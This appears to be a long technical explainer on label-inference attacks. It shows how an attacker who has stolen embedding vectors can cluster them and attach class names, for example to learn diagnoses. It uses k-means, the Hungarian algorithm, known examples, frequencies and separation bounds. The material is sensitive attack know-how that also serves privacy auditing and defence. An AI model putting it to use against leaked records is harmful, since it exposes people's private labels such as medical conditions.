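# Recovering class labels from stolen embeddings by clustering

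## What the attacker holds and what is missing

A neural-network classifier sorts inputs into named categories, such as scans into benign or malignant, or news stories into sport or business. It first computes an embedding, a list of numbers (usually a few hundred or a few thousand) that represents the input. Many systems store embeddings, or send them to other machines, without the category names. Someone who steals them can use a clustering algorithm to group similar embeddings, then try to work out which category each group represents. If this succeeds, the thief learns each record's diagnosis or topic, possibly without seeing any of the records.

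An attacker can group stolen embeddings using only the vectors themselves, but needs other information to name the groups. Published attacks differ mainly in how much of that information the attacker is assumed to have.

### Encoder, head and embedding

*Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) describes a classifier as two functions applied in sequence. The first is the encoder, the layers that turn an input x into a vector h(x), called an embedding or feature vector. The second is the head, which has a weight vector w and a constant b for each class. It computes the score w·h(x) + b for each class and returns the index of the class with the highest score. The owner keeps a separate list of what each index means, for example that 3 means malignant. An attacker who has stolen a table of embeddings has the encoder's output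 but not the head or the list.

Training brings embeddings of the same class near each other. Each step raises the score of the correct class and lowers the others, which moves h(x) towards the weight vector of the correct class and away from the rest. Items of the same class therefore move in much the same direction.

Papyan and colleagues trained 480 image classifiers on seven datasets and kept training after the networks had stopped making errors on their training images. The spread within each class shrank towards zero, the class averages moved to equal distances from one another, and the head came to choose the class with the nearest average. They named this neural collapse. It would be ideal for clustering because each class would form one tight group, but the attacker would struggle to name the clusters because none would have a distinctive position that could reveal its class.

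Ordinary networks often stop well short of neural collapse. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found no strong evidence of collapse within the usual length of training, or even after three times that length. *Flat oceans* (2026) found concentrated features in all three kinds of nonlinear network it covered, though the degree varied with the activation function and the layer. In *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model*, Wu and Mondelli (2025) proved that for a small three-layer network trained on well-separated data, the spread within classes and the error on new items can vanish together. That suggests an attacker will find the cleanest clusters where the classification task is easy.

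The depth of the layer that produced the embeddings also matters. In *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) estimated how much each layer's output reveals about the label. The highest estimate in the later layers was 13 to 307 times the highest in the early ones. A layer cannot contain more information about the label than the layer that feeds it, so the estimates are best read as showing how accessible the information is, which is what clustering depends on.

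### K-means on six points

K-means is the standard algorithm for finding such groups. The user picks the number of clusters, K, and K starting centres. The algorithm assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats these two steps until no point changes cluster.

This example has six points in the plane and K = 2, with starting centres at (1, 1) and (4, 2). This is a poor start because both centres lie on the left.

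| Point | Round 1: squared distance to (1, 1) | Round 1: to (4, 2) | Round 2: squared distance to (1, 2) | Round 2: to (7.75, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | 10 | 1 | 61.56 |
| (1, 3) | 4 | 10 | 1 | 49.56 |
| (4, 2) | 10 | 0 | 9 | 23.06 |
| (8, 7) | 85 | 41 | 74 | 4.06 |
| (9, 5) | 80 | 34 | 73 | 1.56 |
| (10, 6) | 106 | 52 | 97 | 6.06 |

In round 1, the first centre gets only (1, 1) and (1, 3). The new centres are the averages of the two clusters, (1, 2) and (7.75, 5). The point (4, 2) is now closer to the first centre, so it switches clusters. The centres move to (2, 2) and (9, 6), nothing changes in round 3, and the algorithm stops with three points in each cluster.

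The arithmetic is the same for embeddings, but in more dimensions. A bad start can leave k-means stuck in a worse grouping than it could have found, so people often run it from several starting points, as scikit-learn's *Clustering* explains. Even with restarts, k-means labels the groups only as "cluster 1" and "cluster 2", without class names. Listing the starting centres in the other order would have swapped the two labels.

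### How vectors get out without labels

Vector databases store embeddings so software can find the records closest to a query, which is how many chatbots look up documents. UpGuard (2025), a security company, surveyed 1,170 internet-facing installations of Chroma, a vector database that requires no login by default, and 406 returned data to an anonymous visitor. Most of those 406 held little beyond experiments. A later flaw let attackers take over a Chroma server before any login check, and about 73% of exposed installations ran a vulnerable version, according to Daily Security Review's *CVE-2026-45829*.

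Someone who steals a Chroma database often doesn't need clustering, because Chroma can store each document's text beside its vector, where the thief can read it. The task is harder when the thief has only the vectors. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) describes vectors stored or sent without their text in caches, in traffic between microservices, and at organisations that keep only embeddings to comply with data-minimisation policies. These vectors usually come from general-purpose encoders that were not trained on the owner's categories, so they may cluster by something other than those categories.

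Participants in joint training share vectors as part of the process. In split learning, a client runs the first layers of a network and sends the resulting activations to a server. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues, 2025) describes a U-shaped variant in which the client also runs the last layers, so the server handles activations without seeing the final output. In vertical federated learning (VFL), the parties hold different features of the same items, as a bank and an online shop might for shared customers, and one party holds the labels. The other parties send it embeddings and receive gradients back. An attacker among these other parties knows far more than someone who has stolen only a table of embeddings, because it also has part of the encoder and the features that went into it.

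The host of a model can also see vectors. Some developers who deploy models on other people's hardware keep the secret parts in a secure enclave, an area of the machine that the host cannot read. *MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026) assumes that the host sees every activation outside the enclave. If the enclave contains the classification head and encrypts its output, the host has the embeddings but not the class labels.

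The attacker may instead have the encoder itself, without its classification head or class list. Copying an encoder can be cheap. *StolenEncoder* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2022) imitated a commercial image encoder for $16.

### The ladder of attacker knowledge

What the attacker knows beyond the vectors can be arranged from least to most:

1. The vectors only.
2. The number and names of the classes, perhaps from a public coding scheme.
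3. The class frequencies, for instance from published hospital statistics.
4. A few labelled examples: items whose embedding and true class the attacker both knows.
5. The ability to run the encoder on inputs of the attacker's choice.
6. Training signals, such as the gradients that flow back to the encoder while the network learns.

An attacker who holds only the vectors must guess how many groups there are and cannot tell which class name belongs to which group. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) describe the same naming problem for a related attack on encrypted search in *More Than You Expect!*, where swapping the hidden category names does not change what the attacker observes. Unnamed groups can still be useful. Pu and Takhirov (2024), in the TikTok report *Embedding Attacks Project*, used k-means clusters in place of labels when guessing whether an item had been in a model's training set.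 The score rose from 0.55 to 0.59 on purchase records (0.5 is chance), but it did not rise on CIFAR-10 images, which clustered badly.

An attacker who knows the class names knows the number of clusters, K, but still has K! possible ways to assign the names to them. If the classes differ in size, their frequencies help, since the largest cluster probably corresponds to the most common class. Labelled examples are more direct evidence, because each example's label is a likely name for the cluster it falls in. The attacker in *Is the Trigger Essential?* (2026) gets such examples by running its own part of a VFL network on a small labelled set and averaging the embeddings of each class. An attacker without the encoder has to recognise known items in the stolen table, which is much harder.

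An attacker who can run the encoder can label the stolen vectors without clustering. They collect public inputs, label them by hand, compute their embeddings and train a new head to predict the labels from the embeddings, then apply that head to the stolen vectors. Access to the raw items makes the task simpler still, because the attacker can name a cluster by looking at its contents, for example by opening ten pictures and seeing that they all show trucks.

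Gradients help the attacker because they depend on the label. With a linear head and the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient at the embedding is the average of all the class weight vectors, weighted by the predicted probabilities, minus the weight vector of the true class. A table of embeddings from a trained model contains no such label-dependent term. An attacker can also have a high level of access without the levels below it. The attacker in *LEA* (2026) takes part in training and knows the task and the number of classes, but needs neither labelled examples nor class frequencies.

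Two related attacks have different goals, but either could serve as a first step here. Reconstruction recovers the inputs themselves, which gives the attacker items to look at. Elaasar and Lopes recovered 47.4% of short health-related prompts exactly, ignoring capitalisation and surrounding spaces, from the vectors of one OpenAI embedding model. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines model extraction as replicating a model's behaviour, typically by sending it queries and training a substitute on the answers. This can give the attacker an encoder to run.

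### Measuring success

Suppose the six points above are scans, with (1, 1) and (1, 3) benign and the other four malignant. K-means has wrongly put (4, 2) in the left cluster with the benign scans. Clustering accuracy is the share of items that get the right class under the best possible assignment of class names to clusters. The best assignment here is benign for the left cluster and malignant for the right, which is correct for five of the six scans, or 83%. Label accuracy is the share that get the right class under the assignment the attacker chose. If the attacker swapped the two names, it is one in six. The attacker cannot compute either figure without the true labels.

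The adjusted Rand index (ARI) measures how well clusters match the true classes, regardless of how the clusters are named. It counts the pairs of items that the clusters and classes both keep together or both keep apart, then corrects for chance. A perfect grouping scores 1 and a random one about 0. For the six scans, the clusters and classes agree on 10 of 15 pairs, which gives an ARI of 0.32.

An attacker can rerun the clustering to check whether it produces the same groups, but stable groups may not match the true classes. In *Auditing Representation-Space Fraud Detection* (2026), two runs of a label-free method agreed on 98.4% of user profiles once the two group names were swapped. The ARI was 0.94 between the runs, but only 0.049 against the true labels.

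Zhang and colleagues report the measures side by side. Their attacker is a server that cannot read the vectors and sees only which records are returned together across 2,000 queries. An attacker with the vectors could compute the neighbours directly and should group the records at least as well, but would have the same problem naming the groups. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset (classes) | Clustering accuracy | Label accuracy, class frequencies known | Label accuracy, 1% of labels known | Always guessing the commonest class |
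|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (4) | 75.4 | 66.9 | 84.3 | 45.1 |
| Yahoo Answers (10) | 57.6 | 36.1 | 64.9 | 31.8 |
| MedMCQA (21) | 31.6 | 7.3 | 47.0 | 9.6 |
| CIFAR-100 (100) | 33.8 | 1.9 | 27.8 | 5.3 |

Clustering accuracy here refers to the groups the frequency-based attack used. The attack with known labels can exceed this accuracy because it also labels individual records from their neighbours. On CIFAR-100, the best assignment of classes to groups would have labelled a third of the records correctly. The attacker who knew only frequencies got 1.9% right, although part of that gap comes from a later step that relabels single records. Labelled examples helped more on CIFAR-100 as they covered more classes. Raising the share of records with known labels from 0.1% to 5% increased the share of classes covered from 6.8% to 92.4% and label accuracy from 7.4% to 43.0%.

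## Choosing a class name for each cluster: a worked example

Suppose a stolen table holds the embeddings of 300 pictures, 100 each of cats, dogs and cars, and k-means has sorted them into clusters A, B and C. The owner, who has the true labels, can count what each cluster contains:

| Cluster | Cats | Dogs | Cars | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 15 | 0 | 105 |
| B | 10 | 80 | 5 | 95 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 95 | 100 |

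The attacker knows the three class names but can see only the totals.

### The six assignments

Three clusters and three names allow 3! = 6 assignments, each with its own label accuracy:

| Name for A | Name for B | Name for C | Correct labels | Label accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | dog | car | 90 + 80 + 95 = 265 | 88.3% |
| dog | cat | car | 15 + 10 + 95 = 120 | 40.0% |
| cat | car | dog | 90 + 5 + 5 = 100 | 33.3% |
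| car | dog | cat | 0 + 80 + 0 = 80 | 26.7% |
| dog | car | cat | 15 + 5 + 0 = 20 | 6.7% |
| car | cat | dog | 0 + 10 + 5 = 15 | 5.0% |

In general, let n(j, c) be the number of items in cluster j whose true class is c, let N be the number of items in the table, and let π(j) be the name that the attacker gives to cluster j. Then

label accuracy of π = [n(1, π(1)) + n(2, π(2)) + … + n(K, π(K))] / N

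An assignment consists of one cell from each row of the first table, with no two in the same column, and its total is the sum of those cells.

The highest of the six figures, 88.3%, is the clustering accuracy. An attacker who gives every picture in a cluster the same label cannot do better. The remaining 35 pictures are in clusters where another class has the majority, and renaming a cluster to correct them would mislabel more pictures than it fixed. Calling cluster A "dog", for example, would correct 15 pictures but mislabel 90. To exceed 88.3%, an attacker has to treat items in the same cluster differently, as Zhang and colleagues did when they relabelled single records based on their neighbours.

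The ceiling depends heavily on the encoder. *Clustering-Friendly Image Representations via Fusion of Global Semantic and Local Relational Embeddings* (2026) applied one clustering method to embeddings from seven image encoders. On CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes, clustering accuracy ranged from 60.9% for the worst encoder to 97.6% for the best. Reworking the embeddings to make them cluster better raised the highest accuracy to 98.5%.

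### Researchers find the best assignment with the true labels

Those percentages assume that someone has already matched the clusters to the right classes. *Marginal Matching Does Not License Factorized Sampling* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which is to run k-means ten times on 2,048 items, keep the tightest result, cross-tabulate the clusters against the true labels, and give the clusters the names that best agree with those labels. An attacker can run k-means and keep the tightest result, but can't do the last two steps without the true labels.

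Papers often don't explain this step. In *Clustering accuracy*, Fränti and Sieranoja (2024) looked at 60 pattern-recognition papers from 2021. Of the 26 that reported clustering accuracy, nine cited a source for the measure and eight tried to define it. The earliest clear formula they could find was in a 2003 paper by Xu, Liu and Gong on grouping documents.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SECOS*, object to the practice for a related reason. They study systems that must sort pictures into classes without labelled examples of those classes. Matching names afterwards can only raise such a system's score, and it requires a labelled test set, which is usually missing in real use. A published clustering accuracy of 90% is therefore what an attacker could reach with the right names, but it doesn't show how the attacker would find them.

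### Random naming gets 1/K right

An attacker with no evidence about which name belongs to which cluster can only assign the names at random. On average this labels exactly 1/K of the pictures correctly, however good the clusters are, because each picture's cluster is equally likely to receive any of the K names and only one of them is the picture's true class.

The average of the six accuracies above is 33.3%. Perfect clusters would give 100% for one assignment, 33.3% for three and 0% for two, which also averages 33.3%. If the attacker picks an assignment at random, better clusters widen the range of possible accuracies but don't raise the expected accuracy. On the CIFAR-10 embeddings with a 97.6% ceiling, an attacker who named the ten clusters at random would expect 10% accuracy.

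The best assignment cannot be worse than the average one, so clustering accuracy never falls below 1/K. In simulations, Fränti and Sieranoja took 5,000 points in ten equal clusters and moved more and more of them to random clusters. Clustering accuracy fell in a straight line but never reached zero. With ten classes the minimum is 10%, so a clustering accuracy of 12% is barely better than the worst possible result.

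### How fast the number of assignments grows

| Classes | Possible assignments | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 22 |
| 20 | about 2.4 × 10^18 | 61 |
| 100 | about 9.3 × 10^157 | 525 |

A bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer that halves the remaining possibilities. Identifying one assignment of names to clusters takes about 22 bits for ten classes.

A computer that checked a billion assignments per second would take four milliseconds to check every assignment for ten classes and 77 years for twenty. For a hundred classes, checking them all would be infeasible. Even so, a large number of classes is not much of a defence in itself, because an attacker with the right kind of evidence does not have to check the assignments one by one.

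### The assignment problem and the Hungarian algorithm

In *The Hungarian Method for the Assignment Problem* (1955), Kuhn considered how to assign people to jobs to maximize the total score, given a score for every person in every job. Naming clusters is the same problem, with clusters in place of people and class names in place of jobs.

The 300 pictures are too easy to show the method at work, because the largest count in each row already falls in a different column. Suppose instead that the clustering was worse, and that the attacker has recognised 17 of the pictures and knows what they show:

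| Cluster | Known cats | Known dogs | Known cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Cats are the most common known pictures in both A and B, but only one cluster can be named "cat". An attacker who started with the highest score would name A "cat", leaving "dog" for B and "car" for C. These names match 5 + 1 + 3 = 9 of the known pictures.

The Hungarian algorithm gives a price to every cluster and every name. The rule is that the prices of a cluster and a name must add up to at least the score of that pair. Any assignment uses each cluster and each name once, so its score can never exceed the total of all the prices. If an assignment's score equals that total, no other assignment can beat it. For the 17 pictures it goes like this:

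1. Price each cluster at the highest score in its row (A 5, B 4, C 3) and each name at zero. The total is 12.
2. Look for pairs whose prices exactly equal their score. These are A with cat, B with cat, and C with car. A and B compete for the same name, so these pairs do not make a full assignment.
3. Lower the prices of A and B by one and raise the price of "cat" by one. The total drops to 11, and A with dog now qualifies as well, because 4 + 0 = 4.
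4. Choose A with dog, B with cat and C with car. Their scores add up to 4 + 4 + 3 = 11, which equals the total of the prices, so this is the best assignment.

Kuhn proved that repeating these steps always ends at the best assignment. In *Clustering Accuracy*, Chung credits Edmonds and Karp (1972) with showing that this takes on the order of K³ operations. For 100 classes that is about a million operations, which a laptop finishes almost at once. Fränti and Sieranoja ran a fast variant on as many as 46,300 clusters before running out of memory.

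Kuhn named the Hungarian method after two Hungarian mathematicians, Kőnig and Egerváry, whose work he built on. In a later history of the method, he wrote that the posthumous papers of Carl Jacobi, who died in 1851, contain essentially the same algorithm.

The shortcut works when the evidence is a sum of separate scores, one for each pairing of a cluster with a name. Counts of recognised items have this form, and so do probabilities once the attacker takes logarithms, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. Distances between classes do not, since each one involves two clusters and two names. Training gradients have a different form, and *LEA* had to split its comparison of whole assignments into two-class problems to reduce the number of tests from the order of K! to K³.

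If the thief has no evidence, every score is zero and all assignments tie. The algorithm still returns one of them, but it is no better than a random pick. More computing time would not help, because the thief lacks the evidence to choose between assignments.

### What labelled examples buy

Suppose the attacker knows the classes of one cat, one dog and one car, each chosen at random from the original 300 pictures. The cat is in cluster A with probability 0.90, the dog in B with probability 0.80 and the car in C with probability 0.95. The attacker therefore names all three clusters correctly with probability 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95, or about 68%.

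The attacker would be able to see most of the failures. In about 30% of cases, two or more of the examples fall in the same cluster, which shows that something is wrong. In fewer than 2% of cases, the three examples fall in three different clusters but still give wrong names. If the attacker picks at random among the assignments that fit the most examples, the chance of naming all three clusters correctly rises to about 83%.

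A few more examples per class help a lot. With three per class, the Hungarian algorithm finds the right names if at least two examples from every class fall in the right cluster, which happens about 86% of the time. With seven per class, a majority falls in the right cluster for every class about 96% of the time.

Naming every cluster correctly is harder when there are many classes, but it also matters less. If each example had a 90% chance of landing in its proper cluster, an attacker with one example per class would name all the clusters correctly 35% of the time with ten classes, but only about once in 38,000 tries with a hundred. About 90 of the hundred examples would still land in the right cluster, which would be enough for an attacker who wants to learn diagnoses.

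An attacker may not be able to choose which classes the known items come from. If the items are drawn at random from K equally common classes, the attacker needs K × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K) of them on average to see every class at least once. That is 5.5 items for three classes, 29 for ten and 519 for a hundred. The attacker can identify the last class by elimination, which reduces the average by K items, to 2.5, 19 and 419.

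This total grows roughly as K log K. Dan, Liu and colleagues proved in *The Sample Complexity of Semi-Supervised Learning with Nonparametric Mixture Models* that on the order of K log K labelled items are enough even when the clusters match the classes only approximately. For simple majority voting, this holds if the right class has a clear lead over every other class in each cluster. The proof shows how the requirement grows, but it is a poor guide to the actual number. For the 300 pictures, its formula gives roughly 450 random labelled items to make majority voting 95% reliable, which is more than the table contains. The arithmetic above gives 96% with 21 examples, seven from each class.

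The experiments also needed far fewer labelled items. *Sample Complexity of Nonparametric Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018), a preprint of the same work, reports naming ten groups of handwritten digits almost perfectly with fewer than 40, although each label had a 10% chance of being wrong. An attacker should expect to need more, because the groups in that experiment came from models fitted to each digit separately, not from clustering.

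The method that did best in those experiments scores each example by how typical it is of each cluster, so an example near the centre of a cluster counts for more than one on the border. It then passes the scores to the Hungarian algorithm. In a test with two heavily overlapping groups, majority voting needed about four times as many examples as this method to find the right names.

Stealing more unlabelled vectors can sharpen the borders between clusters, but it can't replace having labelled ones, because unlabelled vectors don't show which class each cluster represents. *The Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Examples When the Model Is Imperfect* cites an earlier theoretical result that labelled items can be exponentially more valuable than unlabelled ones when each class forms a single group of its own.

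### Knowing only some of the names

An attacker who knows which clusters belong to j of the K classes has (K − j)! possible assignments left. If the attacker knows that cluster C contains the cars, two assignments remain, with accuracies of 88.3% and 40%. Picking one of them at random gives an average accuracy of 64.2%, nearly double the 33.3% from guessing without knowing any of the clusters.

Knowing some of the names greatly reduces the number of possible assignments but barely helps the attacker guess the rest. Suppose there are 100 perfect clusters of equal size and the attacker knows the names of 50. The number of possible assignments falls from about 10^158 to about 3 × 10^64. But randomly naming the other 50 clusters gets only one right on average, so the expected accuracy is 51%.

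### What class frequencies buy

Class frequencies don't help name the clusters, because cats, dogs and cars are equally common among the 300 pictures. All six assignments of names to clusters therefore fit the cluster sizes equally well. The sizes differ slightly (105, 95 and 100) only because of clustering errors.

Suppose the mix is instead 200 cats, 80 dogs and 20 cars, and the same share of each class lands in the wrong cluster as before. The clusters then hold 192, 85 and 23 pictures. Matching clusters to classes in order of size gives the right names and a label accuracy of 87.7% without any labelled examples.

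Matching clusters to classes by size fails when two classes are close in size. With 120 dogs, 110 cats and 80 cars, and the same error rates, cluster A holds 117 pictures, B holds 111 and C holds 82. Dogs are the most common class, but A is the largest cluster because it contains 18 dogs as well as most of the cats. An attacker who matched by size would swap the dog and cat names and label 33.9% of the pictures correctly instead of 87.4%.

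Chance can have the same effect even when the clusters are perfect. Suppose an attacker knows from published statistics that two classes make up 35% and 33% of all cases. In a random sample of 300 records, the rarer class will outnumber the more common one about a third of the time. In a sample of 30,000 this almost never happens, so frequencies are more useful when the attacker has stolen more records. A larger sample does not help if the owner's customers or patients differ from the population behind the statistics.

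Frequencies tend to be least useful when there are many classes, because many are then likely to be similar in size. This fits Zhang and colleagues' results, where frequencies alone worked far better on four news topics than on 100 kinds of picture.

### When the names themselves are evidence

Some encoders, such as OpenAI's CLIP, place pictures and text in the same space, so that a photograph of a cat lies near the phrase "a photo of a cat". If the stolen vectors come from such a model, the attacker can embed the class names and find the cluster nearest to each.

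Liu and colleagues show in *SECOS* how much a list of candidate class names can help. Their system had labelled examples for 50 of the classes in CIFAR-100 and none for the other 50. It used CLIP to compare pictures with the candidate names, and labelled 82.6% of the pictures from the unseen classes correctly, without having to match clusters to names afterwards. A model trained on the labelled examples alone got 14.4% right.

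They had the photographs and trained on them, so a thief with only a table of vectors should expect worse results. The thief would also need the text encoder from the same model. Anyone can download the text encoder of a public model like CLIP, but an ordinary classifier trained on the owner's categories doesn't have one.

### When the number of clusters is wrong

So far the attacker has had one cluster for each class. With more clusters than classes, several clusters can share a name. Suppose k-means had split cluster A into A1, with 88 cats and 2 dogs, and A2, with 2 cats and 13 dogs. Naming both A2 and B "dog" gives 88 + 13 + 80 + 95 = 276 correct labels, or 92%, which is higher than the original maximum. If each name could go to only one cluster, A2 would go unnamed and the best result would be 87.7%.

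Researchers who let clusters share a name typically give each cluster the most common true class among its items, as *Multi-Facet Clustering Variational Autoencoders* (2021) does. The resulting score is easy to inflate by adding clusters, and it reaches 100% when every item has its own cluster. An attacker, however, needs a separate clue to name each extra cluster. With M clusters and K classes, there are K^M ways to assign the names, and random naming still gets 1/K right on average. If each cluster held one picture, naming the clusters would mean labelling all 300 pictures.

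Too few clusters do more damage. If the attacker had asked for two clusters and A and B had merged, the merged cluster would hold 100 cats, 95 dogs and 5 cars. The best labels would then be "cat" for the merged cluster and "car" for C, and they would be right for 65% of the pictures. Every dog would get the wrong label, whatever evidence the attacker had about the names.

An attacker who does not know the number of classes has to estimate it from the vectors. The silhouette score, a common tool for this, compares each item's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster. The attacker tries several numbers of clusters and keeps the one with the best score. Fränti (2026), in *How to evaluate clustering with ground truth?*, lists the silhouette among the indexes that work well in practice, but warns that no index of this type can show whether the clustering has found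 the correct groups.

*CAESAR* (Bacry, Devaux and Jardin, 2026) describes a method for this situation that needs only stored embeddings, so a thief could use it too. The method trains a small network to pull two items together when each is among the other's nearest neighbours, and to push other items apart. It then merges neighbouring items into larger and larger groups and uses the silhouette to decide when to stop. It found 5 clusters in AG News, a collection of news stories on 4 topics, and 21 in a set of pictures from 20 classes.

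On STL-10, a set of pictures in ten equal classes, the method found only 8 clusters, which capped its one-to-one accuracy at 80%. It reached 66.8%. On AG News it reached 78.3%, while the same merging procedure without the trained network scored 4.5%. With four clusters, even useless ones would guarantee 25%. A score as low as 4.5% is possible only if the procedure split the stories into more than twenty clusters, leaving all but four unnamed.

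## How cohesion and separation limit the accuracy of each label

Clustering accuracy is the highest accuracy an attacker can get by giving every item in a cluster the same label. It depends mainly on the embeddings' cohesion, which is how closely the items in each class lie together, and their separation, which is how far apart the classes lie. In the simplest case, the error rate can be calculated from these two properties with a short formula.

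### Two round clusters

Suppose two classes are equally common and the embeddings of each form a round Gaussian cloud, with the same standard deviation s (the spread) in every direction for both classes. The two class averages are a distance D apart. If the attacker knows the averages and assigns each item to the nearer one, the border runs halfway between them, D/2 from each.

Only movement along the line joining the averages can carry an item across this border. An item's position along that line follows a bell curve with spread s, so the item ends up on the wrong side if it strays more than D/2 towards the other class. The probability of this is

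error rate = Φ(−D/2s)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a bell curve with average 0 and spread 1 gives a value below x. The error rate is 15.9% when the averages are two spreads apart, 2.3% at four spreads and 0.13% at six. In a table of 10,000 stolen records, that means about 1,590, 230 and 13 wrong labels.

Labels are more reliable for items farther from the border. If an item lies a distance t from the border, measured along the line, the odds that its label is right are e^(Dt/s²) to 1. With the averages four spreads apart, an item half a spread from the border has odds of about 7 to 1, and an item level with its class average has odds of about 3,000 to 1. An attacker who doesn't need every record can skip the 6% that lie within half a spread of the border, which cuts the error rate from 2.3% to 0.7%.

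Two items from different classes can be barely farther apart than two items from the same class. In a round cloud with 512 dimensions, two items of the same class are typically 32 standard deviations apart, because small differences in 512 directions add up. If the class averages are four standard deviations apart, two items from different classes are typically 32.2 apart. Comparing each item with the class averages still labels 97.7% of items correctly, because averaging over many items removes most of the scatter.

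### More classes mean more borders

With more classes, an item has more ways to end up nearest to the wrong average. This table gives the error rate when all classes are equally common, all pairs of averages are the same distance apart, and the attacker knows the averages:

| Distance between averages | 2 classes | 10 classes | 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 spreads | 15.9% | 52% | 84% |
| 4 spreads | 2.3% | 12% | 38% |
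| 6 spreads | 0.13% | 1.0% | 5.6% |

Real embeddings show the same effect. *Clustering-Friendly Image Representations via Fusion of Global Semantic and Local Relational Embeddings* tests triplets of pictures to see whether one picture is closer to another of its own class than to one from a different class. With one CLIP encoder, this was true for 97.0% of triplets from ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes, and 86.1% of those from CIFAR-10, which has ten. Yet k-means was less accurate on ImageNet-1K (52.2%) than on CIFAR-10 (83.5%).

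A real attacker doesn't know the class averages and has to find them. Lu and Zhou (2016), in *Statistical and Computational Guarantees of Lloyd's Algorithm and Its Variants*, proved how well k-means can do this (Lloyd's algorithm is the usual form of k-means). They let D be the distance between the two closest class averages and assumed that items scatter no more widely than a bell curve with spread s. From a good enough start, with high probability, the share of items in the wrong cluster falls to at most

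e^(−D²/16s²)

after about 4 log n rounds, where n is the number of items. With enough data and strong enough separation, the 16 improves to nearly 8. Lu and Zhou also proved that no method can do better than that in the worst case. The error with known averages, Φ(−D/2s), shrinks at the same exponential rate, so having to find the averages costs the attacker little when the classes are far apart.

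In their simulation of ten equal clusters in 100 dimensions, the error settled at roughly 10% when the cluster averages were 4.2 spreads apart and 0.6% when they were 6.4 apart. These figures are close to what the table above would suggest for ten classes.

The guarantee requires each starting centre to lie well within D/2 of the true average, and Lu and Zhou give an example where k-means fails when the starting centres are off by exactly D/2. They get good starting centres from spectral clustering, which first reduces the data to the few directions that carry most of its variation. The required separation also grows with the number of classes, and for equal classes and plenty of data, D must be at least some multiple of K × s. In a second simulation, k-means didn't reach the best possible error rate when there were many clusters.

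Label accuracy also depends on the number of stolen vectors, n. The proof divides the ratio D/s by √(1 + Kd/n), where K is the number of classes and d is the number of dimensions. For 300 pictures in three classes with 512-dimensional embeddings, this divides the ratio by about 2.5. With 30,000 pictures, it reduces the ratio by less than 3%. The theorem leaves some of its constants unspecified, so an owner can't use it to certify that a particular table is safe or exposed.

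### Tight clusters can still overlap

The error formula depends only on the ratio D/s. Dividing every embedding by ten makes each class ten times tighter but also brings the classes ten times closer together, so the error rate stays the same. Two classes with a spread of 0.1 and averages 0.2 apart are very compact, but 15.9% of their items are on the wrong side. With a spread of 5 and averages 30 apart, only 0.13% of items are on the wrong side. An encoder that turned every scan into the same vector would have perfect cohesion, but its embeddings would reveal nothing about the classes.

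### When k-means cuts in the wrong place

K-means looks for the grouping with the smallest total squared distance from items to their cluster centres. That grouping puts the border between classes in the right place if the classes are round and equal in size, but it may not for other shapes and sizes, even if the classes hardly overlap.

If two equally common classes each have a standard deviation of 10 horizontally and 1 vertically, and one class's average is 6 above the other's, a head trained on labelled items can separate them with a horizontal line and get 0.13% wrong. Splitting the items by class lowers their average squared distance to their group's centre by 3² = 9. Splitting them into left and right halves, which cuts through both classes, lowers it by about 64. The best k-means grouping is therefore the left-right split, which has a clustering accuracy of 50%.

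Running k-means from several starting points makes this mistake more likely. The algorithm can also converge to the correct grouping, but an attacker who keeps the tightest result will discard it. Dividing each coordinate by its overall spread before clustering would solve the problem in this example, but on other data it can magnify coordinates that contain only noise. The attacker could also fit a model that estimates the shape of each cluster, but this requires estimating more parameters from the same number of vectors.

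Some classes consist of several separate groups. *VLM4Cluster* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) ran k-means on embeddings from a small CLIP encoder and got a clustering accuracy of 52.7% on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. Accuracy fell to 48.6% on the dataset's coarser labels, which merge the 100 classes into 20, even though fewer classes should make the task easier. One of the 20 classes combines lawn mowers, rockets, streetcars, tanks and tractors, which don't look much alike.

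Unequal class sizes cause a similar problem. Suppose 990 of 1,000 scans are benign and ten are malignant, in round clouds whose averages are four spreads apart. Separating the two classes lowers the average squared distance by 0.01 × 0.99 × 4² = 0.16 (in units of s²), while cutting the benign scans in half lowers it by at least 0.64. K-means will therefore tend to return two clusters of about 500, with a clustering accuracy of about 50%, whereas calling every scan benign would be 99% accurate. The averages would have to be about nine spreads apart for the correct split to give the lower total squared distance. An attacker who knows that the disease is rare would at least notice that something is wrong.

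Lu and Zhou's guarantee doesn't cover a case like this. It requires n × α² to be at least a constant multiple of K log n, where n is the number of items, K is the number of classes, and α is the share of items in the smallest class. With two classes and α = 1%, n must be at least about 250,000 even if the constant is 1.

K-means still minimizes squared distance when the number of clusters, K, is wrong. If K is too small, it tends to merge the classes whose averages are closest. If K is too large, it adds a split where that reduces squared distance the most, often through the largest or most spread-out class, whether or not that class has real subgroups.

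### The silhouette score

An attacker can compute the silhouette score, mentioned earlier as a guide to the number of clusters, without any labels. For each item, let a be its average distance to the other items in its cluster. Let b be its average distance to the items of another cluster, taking the cluster for which this is lowest. The item's score is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

and the silhouette score of the whole grouping is the average over all items. It runs from −1 to 1. A score near 1 means compact, well-separated clusters, a score near 0 means that they overlap, and a negative score means that items are typically closer to another cluster than to their own.

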